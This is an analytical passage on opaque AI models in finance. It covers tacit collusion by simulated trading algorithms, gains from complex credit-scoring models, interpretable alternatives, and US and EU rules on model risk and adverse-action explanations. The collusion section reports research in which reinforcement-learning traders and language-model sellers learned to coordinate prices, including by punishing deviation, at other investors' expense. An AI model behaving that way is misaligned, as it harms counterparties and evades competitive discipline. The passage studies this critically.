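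The 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, by Chen and colleagues, reported that the returns of AI-driven hedge funds moved together more than those of other hedge funds. The 2026 version reports the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.021 between AI-driven funds and 0.124 between the others (a correlation of 1 would mean that they moved in step). Because the result reversed between versions, it is weak evidence either way. AI-driven funds were also only 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023, so the study had few of them to compare.

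Crowding could get worse as more firms build on the same few language models. WatersTechnology's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* reports that Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told European regulators that strategies these models generate show "very strange, correlated trading behavior". *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that a market designed to cope with unrelated mistakes may not cope when traders all make the same one.

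### Algorithms that learn to collude

Similar algorithms can also raise their owners' profits at other investors' expense. Suppose two funds know a share is worth $12 more than its price. Every million shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 4 million shares. The price rises by $8, and each fund earns $4 a share, or $16 million. If each buys only 3 million, the price rises by $6, and each earns $6 a share, or $18 million.

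Both funds therefore earn more by holding back, but each is tempted to cheat. If one buys 4.5 million shares while the other buys 3 million, the first earns about $20 million and the second $13.5 million. When both hold back, investors who sell to them get a lower price. The share price also ends up $6 below its true value instead of $4, so it is less informative to everyone else.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which the well-informed traders were reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from their profits. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earn more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate.

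The algorithms did this in two ways. One was a form of punishment, in which a suspicious price movement led them to trade aggressively, which made cheating unprofitable. The other was a shared mistake. An algorithm that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck could give up aggressive trading for good and never learn that it was profitable on average. When all the algorithms made this mistake, they all traded cautiously and earned more.

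Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was none. Whether there was an agreement matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but investors who trade with the funds get the same bad price either way.

Researchers also disagree about which algorithms do this. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) cites research that attributes such profits to simple algorithms that explore their options poorly. If that is right, better algorithms might compete more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* also describes simulated auctions in which sellers run by language models colluded more when they could communicate, and some models tended to collude more than others. All this evidence comes from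 simulations, which are much simpler than real markets.

If collusion does happen in real markets, a firm is unlikely to discover it by testing whether its model makes money. A colluding model would pass a trial like Man's, and the firm would then give it more money to trade. As with Michigan's fraud detector, the flaw would bring in money for the adopter and harm other people. To find it, someone would have to study how the algorithm responds to its rivals. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) does this for algorithms that carry out large trades, examining whether they learn behaviour that supports coordination as well as whether their profits are high.

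This kind of collusion may be preventable without understanding what a model has learned. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), simulated sellers settled on collusive prices when they used a common method called Q-learning, but on competitive prices when they used "no-regret" methods, which move away from actions that have done worse on average. But if both funds in the example switched to methods that made them compete, each would earn $16 million instead of $18 million, so neither has much reason to switch unless it is forced to.

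## What do lenders gain from complex models, and what does explaining them cost?

A lender can measure an opaque model's value more directly than a hedge fund can, because it can run its old and new models on the same past borrowers and compare the forecasts with what happened. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, made this comparison using the records of 424,546 people who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. It counted borrowers as defaulters if, within 12 months, they fell 90 days behind, went bankrupt or failed to pay in some similar way.

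They built two models from the same credit files. One was a logistic regression, the traditional method, which turns a weighted sum of facts about a borrower into a probability of default. It consisted of five small models for different kinds of borrower, such as people with a history of serious arrears. The other used XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, and added up the outputs of 1,414 decision trees.

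They then tested both models on the quarter of borrowers they had kept out of the training data. If you pick one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the logistic regression rates the defaulter as the bigger risk 86.5% of the time, and XGBoost does so 88.3% of the time. This measure is called the AUC, and random guessing would score 50%. XGBoost's AUC is about 2% higher than the logistic regression's.

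Zhao and Cochran also simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted chance of default is below a cut-off. Mainstream lenders would typically use about 3%, and lenders to people with poor credit about 7%.

| Cut-off | Applicants approved: logistic regression | Applicants approved: XGBoost | Defaulters approved: logistic regression | Defaulters approved: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
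| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At the 3% cut-off, XGBoost approves nearly 4% more people than the old model, but fewer of the eventual defaulters. At 7%, it approves almost the same number of people but chooses them better.

### The gain in money

A hypothetical lender has 100,000 applicants a year, of whom 4,000 would default if given a loan, which is roughly the default rate that the study's approval figures imply. The lender makes 200 on each repaid loan and loses 6,500 on each default, so a loan with a 3% chance of default roughly breaks even.

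| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 65,180 | 67,660 |
| Loans that default | 496 | 449 |
| Loans repaid | 64,684 | 67,211 |
| Yearly profit | 9.71 million | 10.52 million |

The opaque model is worth about 810,000 a year, or 8% of the lender's profit. About 505,000 of this comes from lending to more people who repay, and the rest from avoiding 47 defaults. The lender would need about 1.2 million applicants a year to save the 10 million a year in the running example.

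The number of approvals is a poor guide to the gain. A lender with a 7% cut-off has to charge more, and would need to make about 490 on each repaid loan to break even at that risk. With the same applicants, XGBoost would bring the lender hardly any new customers but would prevent 188 defaults, for a total gain of about 1.4 million.

The real gain could well be smaller. Zhao and Cochran tested the models on borrowers from the same 12 months as the training data, whereas a bank has to predict what later borrowers will do. They chose loans whose first year ended before the pandemic, so the test doesn't show how either model would perform in a shock. They also put no limit on the number of facts XGBoost could use, while banks often limit the number to make a model easier to explain. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, supported the study. Zhao and Cochran point out that even a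 more accurate model can be less profitable for some lenders. A credit card company that earns its money from customers who carry a balance needs a model that assesses those customers well, and may not care how well it ranks everybody else.

The gain also depends on the data. When both models used only a standard credit score and bank-account records, XGBoost's advantage in AUC shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 0.2. A credit score already summarises most of the credit file, so a complex model has fewer patterns left to find.

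### Does a model that people can follow predict worse?

FinRegLab compared XGBoost with a traditional model, not with the best model that a person could follow. The lender would therefore lose at most 810,000 by insisting on a model it understands, and possibly much less.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and colleagues argue that a model people can understand can predict as accurately as a complex one. In 2018 they entered a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which had released data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions. Rudin's team won a special award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes its entry.

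The model sorts 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups, such as arrears and length of credit history, and gives points for each fact according to the range it falls in. One fact is an outside estimate of the applicant's overall risk, where a higher number means lower risk. An applicant who scores below 64 gets 1.799 points, one between 71 and 76 gets 0.269, and one at 81 or above gets −1.094. The model turns the points in each group into a probability of default, then combines the ten probabilities into a final one. The team also added some common-sense constraints, such as never letting a longer credit history count against an applicant.

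A loan officer can check this calculation one group at a time. The calculation is also the explanation, which avoids a problem with post-hoc explanations: they can give conflicting advice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a credit agency praises a customer for using little credit but warns in the same report that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky, so the customer can't tell whether to borrow more or less.

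The team's model had an AUC of 80.6%. XGBoost scored 78.2% on the raw numbers and 80.0% on the ranges that the team's model used. The ranges helped plain logistic regression even more, raising its score from 77.1% to 80.1%. On these data, preparation mattered more than the choice of method. Scores varied by two or three points between rounds of testing, so the small differences among the best models mean little.

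Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result on the same data in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*. The opaque models did only slightly better than a traditional scorecard built from 16 variables, although the paper begins by arguing that banks lose accuracy when they stick to simple models. The best model was a logistic regression that used smooth curves instead of straight lines. They attribute the scorecard's success to simple data and thorough preparation by hand. They expect machine learning to gain an advantage as lenders add transaction records and other sources, because preparing hundreds of variables by hand is slow and expensive.

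The competition data were unusually favorable to simple models. The dataset had few applicants and few facts about each, and one of those facts was already a summary of the applicant's risk. With more data, simple models compare less well with complex ones.

| Study | Data | Model that is easier to follow (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 10,000 applicants, 23 facts each | Ten-group points model: 80.6% | 80.0% |
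| Zhao and Cochran | 424,546 borrowers, credit score and bank-account data | Logistic regression: 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Zhao and Cochran | The same borrowers, detailed credit files | Logistic regression: 86.5% | 88.3% |

Other comparisons disagree as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general claim that interpretable models don't usually lose accuracy, and that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data such as loan records. But *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets, in which methods that combine many models gained three to five points of AUC.

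Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the simple model. A standard logistic regression is easy to beat, but newer interpretable methods can fit curved relationships that it misses. One of them, the explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each fact and adds the curves up. Some versions also add curves for pairs of facts. Anyone can look at the curve for income and see how the model treats it. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that in tests from 2023 this method did about as well as XGBoost. If that held for FinRegLab's credit files, the lender could have nearly all of the 810,000 and still be able to read its model.

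Lenders can also compromise with a hybrid model, which keeps a logistic regression and adds a separate correction for the patterns it misses. The version in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* varies the weight of the correction for each applicant according to how uncertain the logistic regression's prediction is. It also calculates how much of the final prediction comes from the logistic regression, the part that people can read. A lender could send an application to a loan officer whenever that share is low.

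Even when an interpretable model predicts just as well, it can cost more to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. Preparing the data by hand also takes skilled people. But a lender pays most of these costs once per model, while any loss of accuracy affects every loan.

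If an interpretable model gave the invented lender only half of the gain, the lender would give up about 405,000 a year, or 2 million over five years. Suppose being able to read the model lowered the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to 2%, as a clean study does in the running example. Giving up the 2 million would then be worthwhile if a flaw would cost more than about 25 million, which is more than two and a half years of the lender's profits. Counting the harm to applicants might justify it for a smaller flaw too. But the chance of a hidden flaw falls only if somebody reads the model and asks where it would fail.

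### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should ban lenders' opaque models or allow them but control them through a simple summary.

In their theory, the lender wants the most accurate scores it can get, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups or fewer losses in a recession. The lender's model is too complicated for the regulator to take in. The regulator sees only a linear regression that approximates the model's scores using a few inputs, and can require the weights in that regression to take particular values. The lender complies and leaves the rest of its model as it was:

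final score = the summary, with the regulator's weights + everything in the lender's model that the summary leaves out

The alternative is to make the lender use a simple model that the regulator can control completely. With L for the score the lender would ideally give each applicant and R for the score the regulator would, allowing the complex model is better for the regulator when

min E[(L − R − x·b)²] < min E[(R − z·c)²]

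x stands for the inputs in the summary, z stands for the inputs in the simple model, and b and c are the best-fitting weights. E means the average over all applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the summary does not capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model does not capture.

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a home-equity line, a loan secured on the borrower's house. Having one is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a recession. Suppose the lender's model adds 4 points to an applicant's score for having one, while the regulator, thinking of a recession, would subtract 2. Suppose too that the summary covers only past defaults, which are unrelated to having a home-equity line. The regulator then can't correct the model, which is off by 6 points by the regulator's standard.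 A simple model based only on past defaults ignores home-equity lines, so it is off by only 2.

The theory squares the errors, so the comparison is 36 against 4. The regulator should insist on the simple model unless the complex one captures other patterns worth more than 32 on the same scale. But if the summary included the home-equity line, the regulator could correct its weight and remove the disagreement, and the complex model would be better. So the regulator needs a summary of the inputs it disagrees with the lender about, which may not be the ones that affect the score most.

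Sometimes no summary of the model is necessary. If the regulator and the lender agree on how risky each applicant is, and differ only in that the regulator cares more about certain kinds of applicant, a flexible model with enough data suits both because it can fit each kind separately. A simple model has to compromise between kinds of applicant, so banning complex models would create a disagreement over which kinds to fit best.

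### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, using 80% of them to train the models. The lender's model was a set of boosted trees with 518 inputs, and it approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The simple models were linear regressions on five inputs. None of the models used ethnicity.

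The regulator wanted to reduce the difference between the average chances of repayment that the model predicted for majority and minority applicants. It could use a general summary, based on the five inputs that best explained repayment, or a targeted one, based on the five that best predicted whether an applicant belonged to a minority. The table shows the gap in approval rates that each model's predictions produced.

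| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted summary removed the gap in approval rates and raised the error by about 10%. The simple models raised it by 18% to 22% and left some of the gap in place. (The paper's introduction says that a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point. Its table of results shows a gap of 1.0 point remaining, so the simple models removed most of the gap, and their main drawback was that they predicted worse.)

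This is good evidence that an outsider can correct a particular fault in a model without understanding all of it, but weaker evidence against interpretable models. A linear regression on five inputs is far cruder than the model Rudin's team entered in the competition, with its 23 facts and its ranges. If a better interpretable model predicted almost as well as the boosted trees, the right side of the inequality would be close to zero, and the regulator should prefer the interpretable model even if the summary missed only a little of the disagreement. So the result reverses when a simple model loses little accuracy, or when the disagreement is large and spread over too many inputs for a summary to capture.

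The regulator in the test is also very well informed, because it trains its own complex model on the same data to decide which weights to demand. Few real regulators could do that for every lender. The lender in the theory cares only about accuracy, but a lender that wanted to hide something could put it in the part of the model that the summary leaves out.

A second test, on recessions, assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected would all default in a downturn and that none would default otherwise. The regulator cared only about the downturn, while the lender gave it a weight of 20%. The targeted summary cut the complex model's error in the downturn from 0.178 to 0.156 but raised its error in normal times from 0.093 to 0.125.

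Blattner and colleagues conclude that both the lender and the regulator prefer a well-regulated complex model to a simple one. This is clearly true for the regulator, but by the paper's own figures the lender would prefer the simple model. The lender gives normal times a weight of 80%, and with those weights its average error is 0.131 under the targeted summary, compared with 0.123 for the simple model it would choose for itself. The test also told the regulator exactly who would default in a downturn, which nobody knows in advance of a real one.

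### Why lenders learn more slowly than traders

A trading firm often sees its results within days or weeks, but a lender waits longer. If it switches models in January, it will have made a year's worth of loans by December, and it will need another year to see how many of the last ones default within 12 months.

The wait is long, and the result may still be unclear. If XGBoost works as well as in the study, the hypothetical lender will see about 449 defaults from its first year of loans. If it is no better than the old model, approving the extra applicants will bring the total to about 575. A lender of that size could detect the difference, but a lender with only 10,000 applicants would have to distinguish 45 defaults from about 58. Even if XGBoost were no better, that smaller lender would see 45 or fewer defaults by chance about once in 20 tries. A small change in unemployment could also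 hide a real difference or create a false one.

Downturns are a bigger problem, because a model may be retired before one occurs. Zhao and Cochran describe a study by Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) in which a machine-learning model predicted defaults better than a commercial credit score, including on data from the 2008 financial crisis. This suggests that complex models don't always fail in a recession, though the next recession may not resemble that of 2008.

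The people who pay for a lender's mistakes are also different. When a trading model is wrong, the fund and its clients usually lose money. When a credit model is too strict, people who would have repaid go without a loan. These errors are far more common than defaults. The invented lender's old model rejects 34,820 people a year, and about 31,300 of them would have repaid. XGBoost still rejects about 28,800 people who would have repaid. (This isn't carelessness. When a default costs over 30 times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender does best to turn away many people who would probably repay.)

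A change of model therefore alters who bears these errors as well as how many there are, which a lender that looks only at its total losses would miss. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, at the 3% cut-off, the approval rate for people with serious recent credit problems rose from 8.5% to 13.1%, while the rate for people with clean records fell very slightly. Approvals rose by 3.5 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants and by 2.5 points for white applicants. Zhao and Cochran also cite a less encouraging study of mortgages by Fuster and colleagues (2022), in which machine learning raised approvals a little for every group but widened the differences in the interest rates they would pay.

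Chen and colleagues argue that credit differs from trading because trading firms can make decisions without explaining them to investors, while lenders must give applicants reasons. Man Group's worries about its clients suggest that investors want reasons too. But investors who don't get them can take their money elsewhere, while an applicant with poor credit may not find another lender.

### Who has adopted complex models, and who hasn't

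According to Zhao and Cochran, the US lenders that have moved to machine learning are mainly large banks and financial technology companies. Smaller lenders have mostly held back, partly because they have less to gain. A lender with 10,000 applicants a year would gain about 81,000, which might not pay for one specialist, while one with 5 million would gain about 40 million. But much of the work of building, checking and documenting a model is the same for both.

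FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with American banks, gives further reasons why lenders hesitate. Small and mid-sized banks are unsure what regulators expect, how to meet the legal duty to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and how to run the technology. Many find it easier to use an outside supplier, which solves the shortage of specialists but leaves the bank with the kind of model that firms in the British surveys understood least. All this evidence comes from FinRegLab, which supports wider adoption, and from the banks and companies that talk to it. It shows why lenders say they hesitate but doesn't measure how many do.

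Lenders have adopted machine learning in different ways, and many choose something between a scorecard and a fully opaque model. Zhao and Cochran conclude from interviews and a few published reports that nonbank lenders are much more likely than banks to use models with thousands of inputs. Banks often start with a long list of inputs and cut it to a much shorter one. Most lenders seem to combine limits on a model's complexity with post-hoc explanations, although some rely almost entirely on one or the other.

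A lender can keep its credit data and switch to machine learning, or keep logistic regression and add bank-account records. Zhao and Cochran recommend the second option to lenders that aren't ready for machine learning, because it raised approvals at the 3% cut-off from 65.2% with a credit score alone to 66.3%. But it also let through more defaulters. For the invented lender, it would be worth only about 70,000 a year before the cost of obtaining the records, less than a tenth of the gain from XGBoost.

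Other banks use machine learning only for a "second look" at people whom the traditional model has rejected. This kind of pilot suits lending well. If the new model is too strict, nobody is worse off, because the old model had already turned those people down. If it is too lenient, the bank will make some bad loans, but it can limit their number. The bank also learns whether some of the people it used to reject would have repaid, which it couldn't have learned from its old records. But it doesn't learn how the new model would treat the applicants whom the old one approves, who are most of its business.

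## How much understanding do financial regulators require?

Small and mid-sized American banks told FinRegLab that they were unsure what regulators expected of a machine-learning model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rewrote those expectations. Their guidance is mainly about losses to the bank itself. A lender's duties to the people it refuses come from consumer law, and it can often meet them without understanding its model.

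### From theory to comparison

Bankers know the old guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve letter that it was sent out with, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The full text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), called for banks to document each model's theory and logic, which published research should generally support. This documentation was also meant to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked.

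An opaque model could meet part of this standard. Researchers have published plenty of work on gradient boosting, and a bank can record exactly how it trained a model. But nobody could learn from those records why 1,414 decision trees give a poor score to an applicant who looks safe, so a strict examiner had grounds to object.

The replacement is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It says that reviewing the theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Interpretability measures presumably include post-hoc methods such as SHAP. Benchmarking means comparing a model's results with another model's.

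| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Theory behind the model | Documented, and generally supported by published research | Reviewed where important; other assessments may be more practical |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | As often as the model's risk and other circumstances warrant |
| Use without full validation | Possible where data are lacking, with precautions | Also possible for an urgent business need, with precautions |
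| Banks it mainly concerns | All those the agencies supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Benchmarking can be a reasonable substitute for a longer study. Suppose the owner in the running example could compare the opaque system with others in three months, for 250,000, and find half of all flaws. Using the system only after that check would be worth

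−0.25 + 0.95 × 47.5 − 0.05 × 300 = 29.9

That is almost the same as the 29.8 million the year-long study was worth, because with the quick check the owner loses only three months of savings. But the quick check is worse for outsiders because it misses more flaws. If 60% of any loss falls on them, they can expect to lose 9 million instead of 3.6 million.

A benchmark shows where two models disagree, but not which of them is right, and it doesn't reveal any flaw they share. If a bank trained both on loans from prosperous years, they may agree closely and both fail in a recession. The 2011 letter warned that in good times, estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect worse conditions.

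The 2011 guidance also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may wrongly believe that a model is safe because its results look favourable to their institution. Both versions therefore recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from competent, independent people with enough influence to get a model changed. The warning fits Michigan's fraud detector well, but under the new definition of a model, a fixed-rule system like Michigan's would probably not count as one if a bank ran it.

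### Urgency and enforcement

The old guidance already accepted that a bank might lack the data to validate a model fully. Under the new guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but "an urgent business need" can justify earlier use if the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on the model's use or closer monitoring. This resembles the pilot in the running example, which was worth nearly as much as the study.

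The guidance doesn't define urgency, and a rival's launch might well seem urgent to a bank. In the earlier example of two competing banks, a rule requiring both to study first would have made both better off. An exception that either bank can invoke does much less to stop the race.

Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the change is smaller than it may appear. But a manager who wants to skip a study can now cite an explicit statement in the guidance on models.

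The OCC (2026) described the revision as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". An American Banker commentary, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, describes the change in terms close to option value, saying that the old guidance was about the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. However, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

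How much an examiner should care about an unexplained model depends on whose losses count. In a Federal Reserve (2026) speech on AI, the speaker said supervisors were giving priority to problems that lead to a bank's failure. The new guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A credit model that turns away thousands of people who would have repaid is unlikely to bring down a bank. An examiner could therefore apply the guidance well and still pay little attention to harm outside the bank, even though banks adopt unexplained models too soon because they don't bear that harm.

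### Generative AI and "super intelligence"

SR 26-2 covers gradient boosting and other traditional machine-learning methods, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to decide how to control these excluded models, which are the hardest to explain.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies planned to publish a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". Nearly three months later, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. Such a request collects opinions and imposes no duties, though banks may read it as a sign of rules to come. After an earlier request about machine learning, the Risk.net article *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported worries that new rules would stifle promising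 models that are hard to explain.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a June Reuters report that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own set of questions and risk tiers in September.

On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term follows a recent executive order and covers what American law used to call artificial intelligence, so it doesn't mean that a system is cleverer than people. The OCC suggests judging a system by its potential consequences and its freedom to act, not by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

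Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists nine possible risk factors, including explainability and reversibility. For more consequential systems, a bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system and recover. In the running example, immediate adoption was the better choice if a flawed system could be stopped before it had done 45% of the damage, so the emphasis on stopping is sensible. But someone has to notice a flaw before the bank can suspend the system in response, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

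### What a rejected applicant must be told

American lenders also have a separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit, which no bank regulator can waive through guidance. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an *adverse-action notice*, normally within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

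Even for a simple scorecard, the principal reason for denying credit depends on which group the applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for the length of their credit history. People who only just qualified averaged 30 and 18, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in income. The averages for all applicants were 26 and 22, so compared with them, the larger shortfall is in credit history. Regulation B's official commentary accepts either method.

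With an opaque model, the lender also has to work out what each fact contributed. Suppose a model predicts a 2% chance of default for applicants with a short credit history, high card balances or neither, but 6% for those with both. The explanation method SHAP would divide the extra four points equally between the two facts, and the notice would list both, although the applicant could qualify by changing only one. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) recommends that lenders check whether an explanation method is reliable for their particular use.

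The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, warned lenders in two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023, that complex algorithms don't change their duty to send a proper notice, according to Law360's *3 ways to limit risks of black box AI in financial services*. In the first, the CFPB rejected the defence that a lender didn't understand its own model. In the second, it dealt with lenders that picked the nearest reason from its sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, for example, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

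A circular only interprets the law, and the bureau can withdraw one without asking Congress. If it withdrew them, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires it. But they would have less guidance on how accurate a post-hoc explanation must be, and more room to argue that an approximate one is good enough.

According to the commentary, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A bank could therefore send accurate notices for years without understanding its model.

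### The end of the effects test

Until 2026, Regulation B also gave lenders a reason to look for flaws that hurt particular groups of applicants. Under the *effects test*, a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. If a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excluded, say, women or members of an ethnic minority, the lender had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need. The lender could still lose if a less harmful practice would have met that need equally well.

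In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test from Regulation B because it concluded that the Act doesn't authorise it. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including when a lender chooses a proxy for ethnicity in order to discriminate. But a lender that doesn't know why its model rejects more people from one group now faces much less legal risk under federal credit law.

Some invented figures show how this changes the lender's decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an opaque model excludes a group without good reason, a 30% chance that somebody proves it, and a cost to the lender of 20 million if they do. The lender's expected cost is then

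0.1 × 0.3 × 20 million = 600,000

A study that costs 300,000 and finds 80% of such problems in time to correct them would save the lender 480,000 on average, so it is worth doing. If the chance of having to pay for the problem falls from 30% to 5% without the effects test, the expected cost drops to 100,000 and the study would save only 80,000. The lender would then skip the study, even though the model is just as likely as before to exclude people wrongly.

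The remaining 5% stands for other laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people could bring claims under it based on unequal effects. Some states also have their own laws. A large mortgage lender may therefore have almost as much reason to study its model as before, while a credit card company has less. A future CFPB could also restore the test, although the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith while it was in force.

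The change may even make it legally safer for some lenders not to examine their models. If a lender finds that its model relies on a proxy for ethnicity and keeps using the model, a plaintiff could present that knowledge as evidence of intent to discriminate. A lender that never studied its model has no such finding that could be used against it.

However, the effects test could make lenders wary of any new model that produced a gap between groups, even one that treated minority applicants better than the old model did. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, XGBoost raised approvals more for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. If fear of lawsuits kept a lender from adopting such a model, the test hurt the people it was meant to protect. But a lender that had compared the two models could have used the results to defend the new one, which made the test less of an obstacle.

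### Europe's right to an explanation

European law gives applicants a broader right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

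The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which resisted explaining how it reached its result because the method was a trade secret.

The court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claimed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

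This is a good remedy when a model is opaque because its supplier keeps it secret. It is less helpful when nobody knows how the model works, since an agency can't disclose principles it hasn't discovered. However, anyone who can run the model can find out how different data would change its answer. A bank can tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough after entering that income and checking the result. Unlike many post-hoc explanations, such a statement is true of the model, and the bank can make it without understanding how the model works. The court's suggestion may therefore allow lenders to keep using opaque models that they can query.

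The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds to this right. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation from a person and request a review of the decision.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating a model before anyone is refused credit. It classifies most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The lender must assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it, then monitor it in use. People seriously affected by a high-risk system can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

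These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. None of the duties requires a lender to use an interpretable model. The developer must make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its results and use them properly, which leaves room for disagreement about how much explanation is enough.

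### Protection or deterrence?

Explanations can protect borrowers by exposing mistakes. If a lender refuses someone because of a debt that belongs to another person with the same name, it won't discover the error from its own records, but the applicant may recognise it at once. The Federal Trade Commission found in a 2012 study that about 5% of American consumers had credit-report errors serious enough to affect the terms they were offered. At that rate, about 1,600 of the 32,340 people whom the invented lender turns away each year with XGBoost would have such an error. They can find it more easily if the lender gives an accurate reason for refusing them, because a wrong reason may lead them to check something else.

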